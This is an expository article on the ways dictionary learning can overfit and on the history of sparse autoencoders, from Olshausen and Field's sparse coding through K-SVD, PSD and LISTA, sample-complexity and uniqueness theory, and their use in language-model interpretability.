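# Overfitting in dictionary learning and the origins of sparse autoencoders in interpretability

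## Dictionary learning and the ways it can overfit

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that learn a set of parts from data and describe the data as combinations of a few of those parts. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, researchers apply these methods to a network's internal activity. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and every layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Dictionary learning rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The set is called the dictionary, each direction in it is an atom, and the weights, nearly all of them zero, form the sparse code.

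Interpretability researchers use dictionary learning to find atoms that a person can name, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that computes the code in one pass and rebuilds the activation from it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes SAEs as a standard tool with systematic failure modes. One basic difficulty is that atoms can rebuild activations very well and still correspond to nothing in the text or the network. "Overfitting" can refer to several versions of this problem, which have different causes.

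### Neurons, features and superposition

The obvious parts of an activation are its individual neurons, each of which contributes one number. Interpreting them one at a time works badly because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

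Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, usually as a direction in activation space that may involve many neurons. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

The leading explanation for why a network mixes its features like this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, one active feature also looks like weak activity in others, but this interference stays low if most features are absent most of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks.

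*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three unit-length directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has inner product −1/2. If one feature is active with strength t, reading the activation along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so three features fit into two dimensions without error when only one is active at a time. But if all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish the resulting activation from one with no active features.

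Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Dictionary learning also assumes that features are directions, which according to Barez and colleagues is still a hypothesis with known counterexamples.

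### Two ways to compute a code

In symbols, the model is

x ≈ Ds + b.

Here x is an activation with n entries, b is a constant offset, D is a matrix whose m columns are the atoms, and s is the code. The dictionary is overcomplete when m exceeds n. Bricken and colleagues worked with activations of 512 entries and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. Training looks for the dictionary and codes that minimise, over all activations,

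‖x − b − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁.

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty, the L1 norm of the code (the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients) times a constant λ that sets how much sparsity counts. Atoms have unit length, because otherwise an algorithm could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. People usually care about L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, but minimising error under an exact limit on L0 is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. L1 is a tractable substitute. For a single atom d and a non-negative coefficient, the best value is d·(x − b) − λ/2, or zero where that is negative. The penalty therefore sets the coefficients of weak matches to zero, but it also reduces those of strong matches by λ/2. This reduction, known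 as shrinkage, is an unwanted side effect that several later SAE designs avoid.

The objective does not specify how to find s. In classical sparse coding, an algorithm holds the dictionary fixed while it solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation, then updates the dictionary and repeats. A typical method for the coding step is orthogonal matching pursuit, a form of iterative inference. It picks the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts what that atom explains, and picks the atom that best matches the remainder. It refits all the coefficients after each new pick and stops at a preset number of atoms.

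An SAE replaces the search with a formula, s = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), whose encoder matrix W and thresholds c are learned during training. This is called amortised inference because the same encoder is used for every activation. It takes much less computation than the search, but it is weaker because it computes each coefficient from one weighted sum and one threshold, without comparing atoms.

Suppose unit-length atoms A and B have inner product 0.6 and an activation equals A exactly. Matching pursuit gives A a coefficient of 1, which leaves no residual, so B's coefficient stays at zero. An encoder that takes the activation's inner product with each atom gets 1 for A and 0.6 for B. A threshold above 0.6 would remove the false reading for B, but the encoder would then miss B when it is present at a strength below the threshold. Training can adjust the encoder's directions to reduce such false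 readings, but with more atoms than dimensions, no linear encoder can remove all of them.

Searching more does not guarantee the right answer either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several codes can represent the same activation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed, and that learning the dictionary at the same time makes this ambiguity worse.

### Three meanings of overfitting

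Sample overfitting is the textbook kind, in which a dictionary fits the activations it was trained on better than new ones. It happens when there are too few activations for the number of atoms. To test for it, researchers train the dictionary on one set of activations, freeze it, and compare its reconstruction error on that set with its error on a held-out set from the same source. A higher held-out error indicates overfitting, and more training data shrinks the gap. Sample overfitting is often limited in large SAE runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), for example, used each selected activation only once, so every training batch was new and the training error was already close to a held-out error.

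In noise fitting, atoms reproduce noise or fill empty space instead of matching true directions. This can happen even with unlimited data. *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that when data come from a known dictionary plus random noise, a wrong dictionary that is large enough can have a lower reconstruction error than the true one, averaged over the whole distribution. The wrong dictionary uses atoms that each blend two true atoms. A code limited to k blends has roughly the freedom of a code with 2k true atoms, and it can use the extra freedom to fit the noise. The construction needs a very large dictionary, on the order of the square of the number of true atoms times the dimension, so the result shows that reconstruction error can mislead, but not how often it does.

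A held-out reconstruction test cannot detect noise fitting, because fresh activations contain the same kind of noise and the wrong dictionary absorbs it just as well as it did in training. Iterative inference weakens the test further. Although the dictionary is frozen, the algorithm computes each new code from the same values on which it is scored. Chidambaram and colleagues proposed a stricter version that computes the code from some coordinates of the activation and measures the error on the others. If the noise is independent across coordinates, fitting it in the first set does not reduce the error on the second.

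In recovery beyond the model, dictionary learning finds structure that is really present in the activations but that the network does not or cannot use. Some would not call this overfitting. Bricken and colleagues worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" in this sense, since a network does not solve an NP-hard problem at each layer. The survey by Shi and colleagues gives some mathematical support for this worry. Sparse optimisation can recover a code when the number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, whereas a single linear reading that works for every combination of features needs a number of dimensions close to the square of the number of active features. An optimiser can therefore recover a code when the number of dimensions is too small for such a linear reading.

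That range is not the limit of what a network can use, because networks are nonlinear. In another example from the same survey, two rarely active features share one dimension with opposite signs. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, while a ReLU readout explains nearly all of it. How powerful an encoder can be before it extracts features the network can't use is therefore an empirical question, and answering it requires changing the feature inside the network and observing the output. Held-out reconstruction doesn't help, because it only compares activations with their reconstructions and doesn't test how the network uses them.

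### A dictionary for a plane without features

A meaningless dictionary can look good, as a small example shows. Suppose the data are points on a plane whose directions from the origin cover the circle evenly, as in two-dimensional Gaussian noise. No direction is special, so there are no features to find. We fit m unit-length atoms and represent each point with one atom and a nonnegative coefficient.

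Space the atoms evenly, 2π/m apart, and no point's direction lies more than π/m from its nearest atom. A point at distance r from the origin and at angle θ from its atom gets the coefficient r cos θ. The atom captures a share cos²θ of the point's energy (its squared length) and misses sin²θ. Averaging over all angles from −π/m to π/m gives

captured energy = 1/2 + sin(2π/m)/(4π/m).

Four atoms capture about 82%, eight capture 95%, and sixteen capture 98.7%. Each further doubling cuts the missed share to about a quarter.

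The atoms in the sixteen-atom dictionary are meaningless, since one could rotate them all by any angle without worsening the score, and two perpendicular axes with signed coefficients describe the plane perfectly. Yet the dictionary would pass most quick inspections. Every code has one non-zero coefficient, the fewest possible, and each atom looks selective because it responds only to one wedge of 22.5 degrees. The score is also the same on new points, because the formula is an average over the whole distribution.

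Sample overfitting can occur in the same plane if the algorithm has only sixteen random training points. It can put one atom on each point and capture 100% of their energy, but that dictionary captures about 94% of the energy of fresh points on average. The held-out test detects this failure, while the evenly spaced dictionary passes the test.

The plane is an easy case. In 512 dimensions, 4,096 atoms with one active at a time would capture only about 3% of the energy of points with evenly spread directions. An SAE is therefore unlikely to tile the whole of activation space in this way, and the risk is that it tiles low-dimensional regions within it.

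Actual SAEs sometimes tile. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on points on a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 atoms, the SAEs covered the circle in ever narrower arcs, and the total loss kept falling slightly, levelling off only after dozens of atoms. But when the points also varied in distance from the origin, the SAEs did not tile, and the loss levelled off early. A likely reason is that a fixed threshold selects a wider arc for distant points than for near ones, which prevents the clean division that the one-atom rule above guarantees. Michaud and colleagues left open which case real activations resemble. They also treat the circle as one genuine two-dimensional feature that the SAE splits, whereas the example above treats it as no feature at all. The geometry is the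 same under both interpretations, so they can't be told apart by how well the SAE reconstructs the points.

A dictionary can fit data perfectly without finding its true direction, even when that direction is obvious. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for points along a single line v, using SAEs that cap the number of active atoms and have no L1 penalty. If two atoms lean away from v by the same angle on opposite sides and are equally active, their sideways parts cancel and their sum lies exactly along v. The angle can be almost 90 degrees, and the sideways direction is arbitrary, so two SAEs can both reach zero error with atoms nearly perpendicular to each other's and to v. An L1 penalty would help here, since the leaning atoms need larger coefficients as the angle grows.

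In language models, too, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the atoms have settled. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. SAEs trained on 5 million activations reconstructed the model's activity only modestly worse than the reference did. For one SAE design, however, only 2% of the features closely matched features of the reference. Training on 50 million activations raised that to 29%, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have stopped long before the features settled. A poorly matched feature is not necessarily meaningless, since some features may need more data to take shape.

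More activations reduce sample overfitting but not noise fitting, and a better fit does not prevent recovery beyond the model. A report of overfitting is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind occurred. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported overfitting when they explained why they had turned to the sparse autoencoder, which they called a "weak" method. They had tried dictionary learning on an already trained model, the second of three approaches to superposition that Elhage and colleagues had proposed earlier, and wrote that "standard dictionary learning methods (approach 2) had significant issues with overfitting".

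## Sparse coding and the first sparse autoencoders, 1996–2013

Standard dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder both came out of research on images, well before 2023. Dictionary learning dates from the 1990s, and networks that compute a sparse code in one pass date from the 2000s. The researchers who built those networks mainly wanted to save computing time.

### Edges from photographs

Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals each respond to edges or bars at one position, angle and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tested whether learning a sparse code for natural images would produce similar detectors. Principal component analysis, an older technique, finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. On images, it gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly look nothing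 like the ones simple cells respond to.

They trained on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. As in the previous section, the objective was a squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value used in L1, and got similar results with all three. Training started from random atoms and alternated between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm held the atoms fixed and adjusted the coefficients until the objective stopped improving. After every 100 patches, it moved the atoms slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and it adjusted their lengths as it went. The atoms stabilized after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

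Most of the 192 resulting atoms were small edge-like patterns, each with its own position, angle and scale, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images. Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known parts, and it found those parts even when they overlapped. (Theorists later worked out conditions that guarantee such recovery.)

That dictionary had fewer atoms than a patch has pixels. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field examined overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than pixels, so the atoms must overlap and many codes fit the same patch. Their 1996 paper had already explained that the sparsity penalty helps in this case by forcing a choice among overlapping atoms, in favour of those that best describe the patch.

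### MOD, K-SVD and online learning

Later methods kept the two alternating steps and improved both. If the training examples are the columns of a matrix X and their codes are the columns of S, the total squared error is ‖X − DS‖². Olshausen and Field's update replaces the dictionary D with D + η(X − DS)Sᵀ, where η is a small step size.

The method of optimal directions (MOD), which Kjersti Engan and colleagues published in 1999, goes straight to the best dictionary for the current codes. At that point the derivative of the error is zero, so (X − DS)Sᵀ = 0, and therefore

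D = XSᵀ(SSᵀ)⁻¹.

MOD then rescales the atoms to unit length and returns to the coding step. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein point out in *K-SVD* (2006) that, with the codes held fixed, infinitely many of Olshausen and Field's small steps would lead to the same matrix as MOD's update. MOD's coding step is also faster because it uses methods such as orthogonal matching pursuit instead of gradient descent.

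The algorithm still requires a lot of computation. Without shortcuts, choosing k atoms for one example means comparing the remaining error with the whole dictionary k times, and the algorithm repeats this for every example in every round. The update also requires inverting an m × m matrix, and the work for that grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms.

Aharon and colleagues' K-SVD avoids the large inversion by updating one atom at a time. It collects the examples whose codes use the atom and subtracts what all the other atoms contribute to them. It then finds the direction, with one coefficient per example, that best fits what is left. A singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix factorisation, solves this step exactly. The direction becomes the new atom and the coefficients replace the old ones. Examples that did not use the atom keep a coefficient of zero, so the update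 cannot make any code less sparse. MOD leaves all coefficients unchanged while it updates the dictionary, and Aharon and colleagues attribute K-SVD's faster convergence to updating atoms and coefficients together. K-SVD requires one SVD per atom in every round, but they expected the amount of computation to matter less as computers improved. Neither method guarantees the best possible dictionary, because the joint problem has many local optima.

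Both methods also go through the full training set in each round, which becomes impractical for millions of examples. Online dictionary learning, which Mairal, Bach, Ponce and Sapiro introduced in 2009, avoids this. MOD's formula uses the data only through XSᵀ and SSᵀ, which are both sums over examples. The online method keeps running totals of the two matrices, adds each new example or small batch as it arrives, and adjusts the atoms from the totals, so memory use does not grow with the amount of data. The coding step still requires a separate optimisation for every example.

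### An encoder in place of the search

For object recognition, the coding step was the main obstacle. A finished dictionary needs no more updates, but a recognition system must still code every patch of every new image. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, called this cost prohibitive and trained a network to predict the codes. Their method, predictive sparse decomposition (PSD), minimises

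‖x − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁ + α‖s − F(x)‖².

The first two terms are ordinary sparse coding. The third penalises the distance between the code s and the prediction F(x) of a one-layer encoder, which multiplies x by a matrix, adds an offset, applies a squashing function and rescales each output. For each training patch, the algorithm starts from the encoder's prediction, improves the code by gradient descent, and then adjusts the dictionary and the encoder by one step to fit that code better. After training, the encoder alone can produce the codes.

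Increasing the constant α moves the method from sparse coding towards a sparse autoencoder. With α = 0, the encoder has no influence on the dictionary and the method is close to Olshausen and Field's. As α goes to infinity, the code must equal the encoder's output, and the model becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used α = 1. They wrote that the pure autoencoder was fast and worked well when the number of atoms was close to the number of input dimensions, but that a finite α gave better features when the code was highly overcomplete. The dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues later trained were highly overcomplete, with up to 256 atoms per dimension. However, the earlier result is only weak evidence of a problem with these dictionaries, because Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published no figures for it and their encoder differed from modern ones.

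On a dictionary of 64 atoms, the encoder was more than 100 times faster than feature-sign search, an exact algorithm for the L1 problem, and more than 800 times faster at the sparsity that gave the best recognition. Its codes only roughly approximated the exact ones, with a reported signal-to-noise ratio of 3.1 decibels, which means the squared error was about half the energy of the exact codes. But on Caltech 101, a set of photographs of objects, recognition was at least as accurate with the approximate codes as with the exact ones. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, PSD had the worst reconstruction error of the methods compared but the best recognition accuracy.

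### Explaining away

The encoder loses explaining away, among other things. When one atom accounts for some of the input, the evidence for similar atoms should fall. Gregor and LeCun (2010) illustrate this in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* with two filters for edges at nearly the same angle. If an edge matches the first filter, a good code uses that filter and leaves the second at zero. A one-layer encoder activates both because it computes each coefficient independently.

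The two atoms from the previous section, A and B with inner product 0.6, show how an iterative method avoids this. Suppose the input equals A and the threshold is 0.1. The inner products with the input are 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so an encoder that subtracts the threshold from each returns 0.9 and 0.5. Coordinate descent, an iterative method that changes one coefficient at a time, first sets A's coefficient to 0.9. It then subtracts A's contribution from B's inner product with the input, which leaves 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06. This is below the threshold, so B's coefficient stays at zero.

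Now suppose the input is B at strength 0.4. The inner products are 0.24 for A and 0.4 for B. Coordinate descent sets B to 0.3, which lowers the evidence for A to 0.24 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.06, so A stays at zero. Coordinate descent therefore picks the right atom in both examples with the same low threshold, which an encoder that only takes inner products can't do with any single threshold, as the previous section explained.

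Gregor and LeCun wanted to keep some of this competition at a fraction of the cost. They started from an iterative method called ISTA, which repeats the step

s ← h(Wx + Vs).

The function h shrinks each coefficient towards zero by a threshold, and V, a matrix computed from the overlaps between atoms, makes active atoms suppress similar ones. ISTA finds the optimal code when run to convergence. Learned ISTA, or LISTA, runs a small fixed number of steps and learns W, V and the thresholds from examples of optimal codes. It can get close to the optimal code in fewer steps than ISTA because it only has to work for inputs like those in its training data. A trained encoder therefore depends on the data distribution, unlike an exact search.

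They measured the squared difference between predicted and optimal codes on image patches of 100 pixels. With 100 atoms, the error was 3.29 for a one-layer encoder, 1.50 for one LISTA step and 0.52 for seven steps. With an overcomplete dictionary of 400 atoms, the errors were larger at every depth, at 4.82, 2.45 and 1.62. FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA, needed 18 iterations to match a single LISTA step with 100 atoms and 35 with 400.

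More accurate codes slightly improved digit recognition. Using a similar network based on coordinate descent, Gregor and LeCun got an error rate of 2.65% with no competition between atoms and 2.32% with ten steps of it. Exact codes gave 2.15% but took about four times as long to compute as the ten-step codes. Researchers working on language models have studied the same gap between one-pass and iterative codes again since 2024.

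### The dictionary or the encoder

If crude codes work nearly as well as exact ones, the success of sparse coding might come from the dictionary. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, tested this by training dictionaries in several ways, pairing each with several encoders, and using the features to classify images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each dictionary had 1,600 atoms for patches of 108 numbers. The table gives some of the cross-validation accuracies, in percent. The soft threshold is a one-pass encoder that takes a patch's inner product with each atom and subtracts a constant.

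| Source of the dictionary | Its usual encoder | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 70.5 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random image patches | 76.0 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Matching pursuit, one atom per patch | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

Sparse coding outperformed one-atom matching pursuit by 6.5 points when each method used its usual encoder. The gap vanished when both dictionaries used the same sparse coding encoder, so most of the advantage came from the encoder. A dictionary of random patches, which requires no learning, reached 79.1% on the official test set with a soft threshold. The sparse autoencoder gained about two points when a different encoder replaced its own, but its dictionary still did no better than random patches.

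On NORB, a set of images of toys, the full sparse coding system took more than seven hours on 40 processor cores, while the soft threshold took one hour and was at most 1.6 points less accurate with the same dictionary.

Coates and Ng concluded that the atoms only need to tile the input space roughly, so that some atom lies near any common input. Such a dictionary can work well for classification, which depends only on where an input lies, even if the atoms can't be interpreted. In the previous section, for example, sixteen evenly spaced atoms described a plane very well although none of them meant anything. The recognition scores that made one-pass encoders attractive around 2010 are therefore little evidence that those encoders find true features.

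### Limiting the number of active units

Sparse autoencoders of this period often used a target rate of activity for each hidden unit, say 5%, instead of an L1 penalty. Training penalised the mismatch between this target and the unit's average activity, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ng taught this version in his Stanford lecture notes *Sparse autoencoder*. Makhzani and Frey (2014) noted in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* that the penalty does not make each input's code sparse. If a network's 100 hidden units were all active on the same 5% of images, every unit would meet its target, but the codes for those images would be completely dense.

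Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder computes the inner product of the input with every atom, adds an offset, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. The same weights serve as encoder and dictionary, and each training step adjusts only the units that were kept. Makhzani and Frey wanted a method that needed less computation than MOD, which inverts a large matrix in each round, or K-SVD, which computes an SVD for every atom. They also wanted to find out what sparsity achieves by itself, without the extra penalties and sampling steps of earlier networks.

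With k = 25, a classifier trained on features from a k-sparse autoencoder with 1,000 units had an error rate of 1.35% on MNIST. The rate was 1.95% with features from a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild images from corrupted copies, and 1.80% with features from an autoencoder trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On NORB, the best k-sparse network had an error rate of 8.6%, compared with 9.5% for the denoising autoencoder. The k-sparse networks lost this advantage when Makhzani and Frey trained the whole network on the labels instead of keeping the features fixed. A deep dropout autoencoder then did better on both datasets, with 0.85% errors on MNIST compared with 0.97% for the k-sparse network.

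When k was small, a few units dominated the selection early in training and the others stopped learning. Makhzani and Frey dealt with these "dead" units by starting at k = 100 and gradually lowering it to 15.

Makhzani and Frey also proved a condition under which a single pass is enough. Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two unit-length atoms. If k active atoms have equal coefficients, the encoder picks the right ones whenever k is at most 1/(2μ). The guarantee covers up to five active atoms when μ = 0.1, but not even one at the overlap of 0.6 in the example above. They argued that a network that reconstructs its inputs well must have learned atoms with little overlap. That doesn't follow from the proof, which gives only a sufficient condition and no way to tell from the reconstruction error whether a dictionary meets it.

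### Sparsity as a guard against overfitting

None of these encoders was originally designed to reduce overfitting in dictionary learning. Overfitting to the sample was probably a minor concern, because image patches are easy to collect. Olshausen and Field used about 2,000 patches per atom, and Gregor and LeCun had a practically unlimited supply.

When these researchers discussed regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps a model from fitting too freely, they usually counted sparsity as part of the remedy for overfitting. Makhzani and Frey called the selection of k units a regulariser because it stops the network from using too many units to rebuild one input. More sparsity did not always help, however, as the error on MNIST rose to 2.10% when they reduced k from 25 to 10. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists sparsity, the idea that only a few of the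 possible factors matter for any one observation, among the general assumptions that help a learner.

Image denoising relied on the same assumption. In *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries*, Elad and Aharon (2006) removed random noise from photographs with K-SVD dictionaries, some of them trained on the noisy photograph itself. The method depends on a few atoms reproducing edges and textures but not the noise. Chidambaram and colleagues later proved that a few atoms can also fit the noise when the dictionary is large enough.

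There are only hints in this work that a weaker encoder might itself be an advantage. Bengio and colleagues describe the third term of PSD as a regulariser that favours codes which are smooth and easy to compute. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found some evidence of that smoothness when they coded consecutive frames of a video and counted how often a coefficient changed between negative, zero and positive. The encoder's codes changed less often than the exact ones, which suggests that exact inference was reacting to small differences between nearly identical images. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented this as stability and did not connect it with overfitting.

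Coates and Ng found that sparse coding's iterative encoder outperformed a one-pass soft threshold when labels were scarce. On Caltech 101, with 30 labelled images per class and a dictionary learned by sparse coding, the iterative encoder reached 72.6% accuracy and the soft threshold 67.7%. On STL-10, which also has few labels, the scores were 59.0% and 54.9%. On CIFAR-10 the two encoders were about equal with many labels, but sparse coding pulled ahead as the number of labels fell. Coates and Ng attributed this to the greater need for regularisation and prior knowledge when labels are few. In that setting, iterative inference protected better against overfitting by the classifier, which is distinct from overfitting by the dictionary.

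## What theory says about recovering a true dictionary, 2006–2023

Image researchers judged dictionaries mainly by how the atoms looked and how well a classifier could use the codes. Theorists in the same period tried to prove when one can trust a learned dictionary. Some of their results concern generalisation, meaning that a dictionary reconstructs new samples about as well as its training samples. Others concern recovery, meaning that its atoms match the ones that produced the data, if such atoms exist. The evenly spaced atoms on the plane in the first section show that a dictionary can generalise perfectly without recovering anything.

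### Generalisation from a finite sample

In *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010) bounded how much worse a dictionary can do on new data. In the notation used so far, activations have n entries and unit length, the dictionary has m unit-length atoms, and the training set consists of N independent activations. For each activation, the algorithm may use any code whose L1 norm is at most λ, which here is a cap and not the weight of a penalty. The error is the distance from the activation to its best reconstruction. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, every such dictionary satisfies

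average error on new data ≤ average error on training data + √(nm ln(4λ√N) / 2N) + √(t / 2N) + √(4 / N).

The proof uses a fine grid over the space of dictionaries. At most (4λ/ε)ⁿᵐ grid points are enough to match the errors of every dictionary to within ε. For any one dictionary, the average error on the training data is very unlikely to be far from the true average error. For this to hold across the whole grid at once, the allowed gap between the two averages has to grow with the logarithm of the grid's size, nm ln(4λ/ε). Setting ε to 1/√N gives the largest term of the bound.

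Bricken and colleagues later used sizes in a range that includes 512 entries and 4,096 atoms. At those sizes, with λ = 10 and t = 5 (better than 99% confidence), the added terms come to about 1.11 for ten million activations, 0.37 for 100 million and 0.12 for a billion. An all-zero code has an error of only 1, so the bound is uninformative below roughly 12 million activations, or 3,000 per atom. With 131,072 atoms, the added terms are still 0.69 at a billion activations. A large value doesn't mean that the dictionary overfits, because the bound covers the worst possible distribution and dictionary. The bound is more useful for identifying what matters, mainly the ratio of nm, the number of entries in the dictionary, to N. Activations from neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a billion of them may provide less information than a billion independent samples.

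Vainsencher and colleagues proved nearly the same bound for codes with at most k active atoms, but only for dictionaries whose atoms overlap little. For every atom, the absolute inner products with the k − 1 atoms that overlap it most must sum to less than 1. With 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the largest of these sums typically exceeds 1 by the time k reaches ten.

*Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) extended such bounds to many other penalties and types of dictionary, and to noisy sparse data. The margin again shrinks like √(log N / N). Because the bound covers every dictionary in the permitted class, the best dictionary on the training set must also be nearly the best for the whole distribution, but it can still differ from the true dictionary.

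All these bounds assume that each activation gets the best available code. An SAE uses the code its encoder produces, so its error is at least as large, and the encoder can itself overfit. The grid argument still works for an SAE with bounded weights, but the grid must also cover the encoder matrix, which has another nm entries. That would raise the main term by a factor of about √2. In this worst-case analysis, a learned encoder gives no extra protection against sample overfitting, though it might in practice.

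Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, studied training a dictionary together with a linear predictor that takes the codes as input, for example to classify images. The codes are exact solutions of the L1 problem, not the output of a trained network. The main term of the bound is again of order √(nm log N / N), but the proof also requires the codes to be stable, so that a small change to the dictionary changes them only slightly. Stability can fail when two atoms are nearly identical, because a tiny change to either can move the whole coefficient from one to the other. The reconstruction hardly changes, but a predictor that relies on one of the coefficients can make large errors.

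To rule this out, Mehta and Gray measure how close the inactive atoms are to entering the code. An atom enters when its inner product with the remaining error reaches a threshold set by the penalty weight λ. Let s be the largest number of active atoms in any training code, and suppose that on every training example all but s atoms stay below the threshold by at least τ. The bound then applies once N exceeds 387/(τ²λ), which is 38.7 million for λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01. Another term in the bound grows when some s atoms are close to linearly dependent. Interpretability researchers also read individual coefficients, so they need more than a guarantee about reconstruction.

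### When the data determine the dictionary

No algorithm can recover the order, signs or lengths of the atoms, because changing these and adjusting the codes to match produces the same data. A dictionary counts as unique if nothing else about it can vary. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, who also developed K-SVD, gave conditions for uniqueness in 2006. Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) dropped most of the 2006 paper's assumptions about the learned dictionary and codes.

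The main remaining condition is that no two different codes with at most k active atoms produce the same activation, which means that any 2k of the true atoms must be linearly independent. If the samples are also numerous and varied enough, the true dictionary is the only one of its size that can reproduce them exactly with at most k atoms each.

The reason is easiest to see when k = 2. Samples that combine atoms 1 and 2 lie in a plane, and with enough of them, some pair of learned atoms must span the same plane. Samples that combine atoms 1 and 3 likewise determine another plane, and the two planes meet only along atom 1. The learned dictionary has only m atoms to span all such planes, so one of them must lie along that line. But if atoms 1 and 2 always occurred together, the data would determine their plane but not the two directions in it.

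For random samples, Hillar and Sommer's result requires k + 1 samples from every possible set of k atoms. With 4,096 atoms and k = 10, that is about 4 × 10³⁰ samples. That many are enough, but far fewer would probably do. According to *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (2013), an optimal learner that knows the statistical model behind the data needs a number of samples that grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

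Garfinkle and Hillar's *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) allowed for noise. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. They also showed that the samples need to include only m suitably chosen combinations of atoms, though with many samples of each. For m = 100 atoms and k = 5, their formula still gives 30 billion samples.

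Their theorem also covers a learned dictionary that is slightly too large. Suppose the true dictionary has m atoms, the learned one has m′, and each true atom occurs in r of the combinations that the proof uses. The learned dictionary must then closely match at least m − (r − 1)(m′ − m) of the true atoms. With 100 true atoms and r = 5, the theorem guarantees at least 60 matches for a learned dictionary of 110 atoms, but none for one of 125.

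### Algorithms with a guarantee

Uniqueness is of little use if no fast algorithm can find the dictionary. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, analysed alternating methods like Olshausen and Field's, which worked better in practice than the algorithms with proofs, though nobody could explain why. If the true codes were known, finding the dictionary would be an ordinary least-squares problem with a single minimum. Arora and colleagues proved that once the estimated dictionary is close to the true one, even rough estimates of the codes are good enough for each step to move towards that minimum. The error in each atom then shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor of order √(k/n), and a modified update makes the floor negligible. They also gave a method for finding a close enough starting point.

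Each step of the basic method needs a number of samples of order mk, apart from logarithmic factors. For 4,096 atoms and k = 10, mk is about 41,000, compared with the 10³⁰ above. The price is a much more specific model of the data:

- The absolute inner product of any two atoms is at most μ/√n for some modest constant μ. This is called incoherence.
- The number of active atoms is at most of order √n/(μ log n), and the number of atoms is at most a constant multiple of n.
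- All atoms are about equally common, and any two occur together about as often as chance would predict.
- Active coefficients average zero, are never close to zero, and are independent in pairs.
- The noise is Gaussian, independent across coordinates and smaller than the signal.

Arora and colleagues say that they could relax most of the requirements on the codes and noise by allowing fewer active atoms.

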